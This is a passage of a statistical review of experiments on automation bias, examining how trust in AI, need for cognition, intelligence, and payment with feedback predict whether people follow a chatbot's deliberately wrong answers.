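| Trust in AI | 1.64 (1.14 to 2.35) | 3.47 (1.79 to 6.73) |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.93) | 0.74 (0.36 to 1.51) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (0.48 to 1.02) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.44) |

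Trust predicted both consulting the chatbot and following it. People with higher need for cognition consulted it less, but once they had, they were not significantly less likely to follow it.

In Study 2, trust again predicted both consulting the chatbot and following it. Need for cognition did not significantly predict consulting (p = .10) or following (p = .16), though the analysis of following appears to combine right and wrong answers. Shaw and Nave also report that frequent users of the chatbot scored slightly lower on need for cognition than people who rarely used it (averages of 3.36 and 3.57, p far below .001). But that test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom for 485 people, so it seems to count each person about six times. Allowing for this raises the p-value to about .01.

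Need for cognition may therefore protect people partly by making them less likely to consult AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* does not support this explanation, since need for cognition did not predict AI use in that study.

Need for cognition may still make a difference after people have asked the chatbot, even though Study 1 found no clear link. The study's confidence interval for following wrong answers runs from 0.36 to 1.51, which includes the pooled ratio of 0.46. The pooled analysis had about five times as many people with access to the chatbot, so it could detect a link that Study 1 missed.

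### From an odds ratio to percentages

In Study 1, participants followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they consulted. To see what an odds ratio of 3.47 for trust implies, convert the percentage to odds, multiply or divide by the ratio, and convert back:

- average trust: odds = 0.798 / 0.202 = 3.95
- one standard deviation above average: 3.95 × 3.47 = 13.7, and 13.7 / 14.7 = 93%
- one standard deviation below average: 3.95 / 3.47 = 1.14, and 1.14 / 2.14 = 53%

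The real gap between groups of people is probably smaller than 40 percentage points. Shaw and Nave modeled each participant as having their own general tendency to follow the chatbot, so the ratio of 3.47 compares two people who differ in trust but are otherwise equally inclined to follow it. Real groups include people with different tendencies, and many of them would follow or reject the chatbot's answer whatever their level of trust.

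The invented figures below show what happens when half of a group is strongly inclined to follow the chatbot and half is inclined to check it:

| | Average trust | One standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| People inclined to follow | 95% | 98.5% |
| People inclined to check | 20% | 46% |
| Whole group | 57.5% | 72.5% |

The odds ratio is 3.47 within each half but 1.95 for the whole group. Averaging the percentages pulls the ratio towards 1 without any change in people's behaviour.

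An approximate formula gives the size of the shrinkage:

log of the population odds ratio = log of the model's odds ratio / √(1 + 0.35 × variance between people)

Shaw and Nave do not report this variance alongside their results. In *The Decision to Verify*, a similar experiment, it was 2.02 for agreement with a chatbot's wrong answers. With that value, 3.47 falls to about 2.6, and the two percentages become 91% and 60%.

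Study 3 can be used to check this estimate. There, the model's odds ratio for the effect of payment and feedback on rejecting wrong answers was 4.25, but the raw percentages (42.3% and 20.0%) give 2.93. Shrinking 3.47 in the same proportion on the log scale gives about 2.5, which implies rates of 91% and 61%. So the gap in Study 1 was probably nearer 30 points than 40. All these figures treat 79.8% as the rate for someone of average trust, which is a slight simplification.

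### Weaknesses in the case for trust

Participants answered both questionnaires after the puzzles. A short session with a chatbot is more likely to change how much someone trusts AI than how much they enjoy thinking, so the timing probably favours trust over need for cognition in the comparison.

It is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Beck and colleagues measured attitudes to AI a week before their task and still found that people with favourable attitudes accepted more wrong values. But in the small study by Pitts and colleagues, which also measured both traits beforehand, neither trait significantly predicted accepting bad advice.

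The trust people report afterwards can also differ from their behaviour. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who received feedback gave an assistant that had always been wrong a reliability rating of only 2.5 out of 7. Yet they had followed its advice in 61% of the final conversations, which were about questions they had been unsure of.

The three trust items also don't measure belief in machine superiority. A scale that did might predict errors better or worse than they do, and Shaw and Nave's data can't show which.

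The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, so some people who adopted it would have given it without the chatbot. People with high fluid intelligence or need for cognition may solve more of the puzzles alone, so both traits could predict who appears to adopt the chatbot's answer even if they don't affect how people treat advice.

Looking only at the wrong answers that people consulted can also mislead, because the traits affect who consults. Suppose everyone follows 90% of wrong answers on puzzles they find hard and 40% on puzzles they find easy. People who dislike thinking consult the chatbot on every puzzle, half of them hard, and follow 65% of its wrong answers. People who enjoy thinking consult it only on the hard puzzles and follow 90%. Enjoying thinking would appear to make people more gullible, even though those who enjoy it would follow wrong answers on 45% of all puzzles,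 compared with 65% for the others.

This kind of selection could hide a benefit of need for cognition in the analysis of whether people followed the chatbot. It could also exaggerate the effect of trust, since distrustful people may consult the chatbot only to check an answer they have already worked out. They would then reject its mistakes because they know the solution.

### A comparison that includes every puzzle

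Another of Shaw and Nave's analyses largely avoids this problem. It uses all the puzzles, whether or not people consulted the chatbot, and compares accuracy when the chatbot was set to be right with accuracy when it was set to be wrong. The setting for each puzzle was random. Being good at puzzles raises accuracy in both cases, so skill should largely cancel out.

On average, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right. The traits changed the size of that gap:

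| Trait | Change in the gap per standard deviation | Gap at one standard deviation below average | Gap at one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | × 2.81 | 5.7 times | 45 times |
| Need for cognition | × 0.83 | 19 times | 13 times |
| Fluid intelligence | × 0.69 | 23 times | 11 times |

The effect of trust exceeds that of need for cognition by much more here than in the main analysis. The effect of need for cognition is small but still statistically significant (p = .032). This is the best evidence in the paper that trust in AI is a better predictor than need for cognition of how much a person's answers depend on a chatbot.

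However, dependence is not the same as automation bias, because the gap widens both when people make more errors with a wrong chatbot and when they benefit more from a correct one. The timing of the trust questions also affects this analysis.

### Traits compared with payment and feedback

In Study 3, half of the participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. This gap of about 22 percentage points is similar to the estimated gap in Study 1 between people with average trust and people one standard deviation below average.

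Payment and feedback also made people slightly more willing to follow correct answers:

| | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers followed | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| d′ (telling right answers from wrong) | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| c (general reluctance to follow) | −1.00 | −0.81 |

The large change in d′ and small change in c mean that participants got better at recognising which answers to reject, rather than simply becoming more sceptical. For an employer, this is better than selecting sceptical staff, who may also reject more good advice. But even with payment and feedback, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers.

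Study 3 can't show whether the payment or the feedback made the difference. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, but their always-wrong assistant still persuaded far fewer people when there was feedback, so feedback can work without payment. Rewards alone may do less. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and the experimenters rewarded accuracy.

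### Trust, checking and knowledge of chatbots

*The Decision to Verify* compared trust with a different predictor, how much people know about chatbots. Its 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question appeared beside a chatbot's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Afterwards, they completed four items on trust in chatbots and seven on chatbot literacy, measured as familiarity with AI terms.

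Each standard deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by about 2.0 and with a correct answer by about 1.7. Trust had almost no relationship with accuracy over all six questions, because the benefit of accepting correct answers and the harm of accepting wrong ones cancelled out. People with more trust seem more willing to accept answers in general, rather than worse at judging which ones to accept.

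Chatbot literacy did not significantly predict agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, people with higher literacy were more likely to choose the correct option (odds ratio about 1.5). Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer still had three to choose from, and literacy may have helped them choose the right one.

People differed sharply in how much they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. Participants with higher trust were much less likely to check, as the usual explanation of automation bias predicts.

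But people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and no less likely to agree with it. This may be because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so participants who searched might have found the same mistake again.

Trust still predicted agreement with wrong answers after the analysis controlled for the number of pages people opened. So checking less explains at most part of why people who trusted chatbots more agreed with more wrong answers. They may have given the chatbot's answer more weight than the other evidence they found. But people answered the trust questions last, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

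The strongest predictor of agreement was participants' rating of how hard each question was for the chatbot. Each standard deviation increase in perceived difficulty multiplied the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by 0.15 and with a correct one by 0.21. People's expectations of a machine on a particular question may therefore matter more than their general trust in it. But participants gave these ratings after answering, and someone who has just rejected the chatbot's answer will naturally conclude that the question was hard for it.

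### People who pass decisions to others

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked people before the task how often they thought conversational AI gave correct information. The question measured belief in AI's accuracy but did not ask people to compare AI with humans. They compared this belief with buckpassing, the tendency to leave decisions to other people. Like low need for cognition, buckpassing can lead a person to avoid thinking a problem through, but someone may also leave decisions to others because they are anxious or lack confidence.

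The 810 participants judged whether ten statements about nutrition were facts or myths. They could ask for an AI's verdict, which was wrong on four of the ten, and then for its explanation. They were warned that the AI might not always be accurate.

Mei and colleagues entered belief and buckpassing in the same analysis, along with age, education and knowledge of nutrition. The published results use different scales. Belief divides people into those who thought AI was usually or always correct and everyone else, while buckpassing runs from 0 to 12. The two groups for belief were almost equal in size, so if the underlying belief follows a normal distribution, their averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. This allows a rough conversion to a single scale:

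| Outcome | Belief that AI is accurate: odds ratio per standard deviation | Buckpassing: odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the AI's verdict | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Reporting more reliance on the AI | 1.24 | 1.30 |

Belief and buckpassing predicted both outcomes about equally well, but neither strongly. Buckpassing narrowly missed significance as a predictor of asking (p = .06). The measure of belief was also crude, because it had a single item and the low-belief group mixed doubt with unfamiliarity by including 64 people who did not know what ChatGPT was.

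People who scored one standard deviation higher on buckpassing also spent about 1.2 seconds less on the AI's explanations, compared with an average of 14 seconds. People who usually search carefully before deciding spent longer on them, by about the same amount per standard deviation.

None of these outcomes is an error. When the AI was wrong, participants who asked for its verdict judged 23% of the statements correctly, compared with 57% for those who didn't ask. Some of that difference must arise because people tend to ask when they are unsure. Strong buckpassers did somewhat worse than weak ones after seeing wrong verdicts, but the difference was not significant.

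Mei and colleagues do not report whether belief in AI's accuracy predicted errors. Participants asked for the verdict on only 30% of statements, so the average person saw just over one wrong verdict, too few to score individuals reliably. But pooling the data from all 810 people could still reveal a fairly strong relationship. Mei and colleagues have published the data, so others could test whether belief measured before the task predicts who accepts the wrong verdicts, and whether it still does after controlling for buckpassing.
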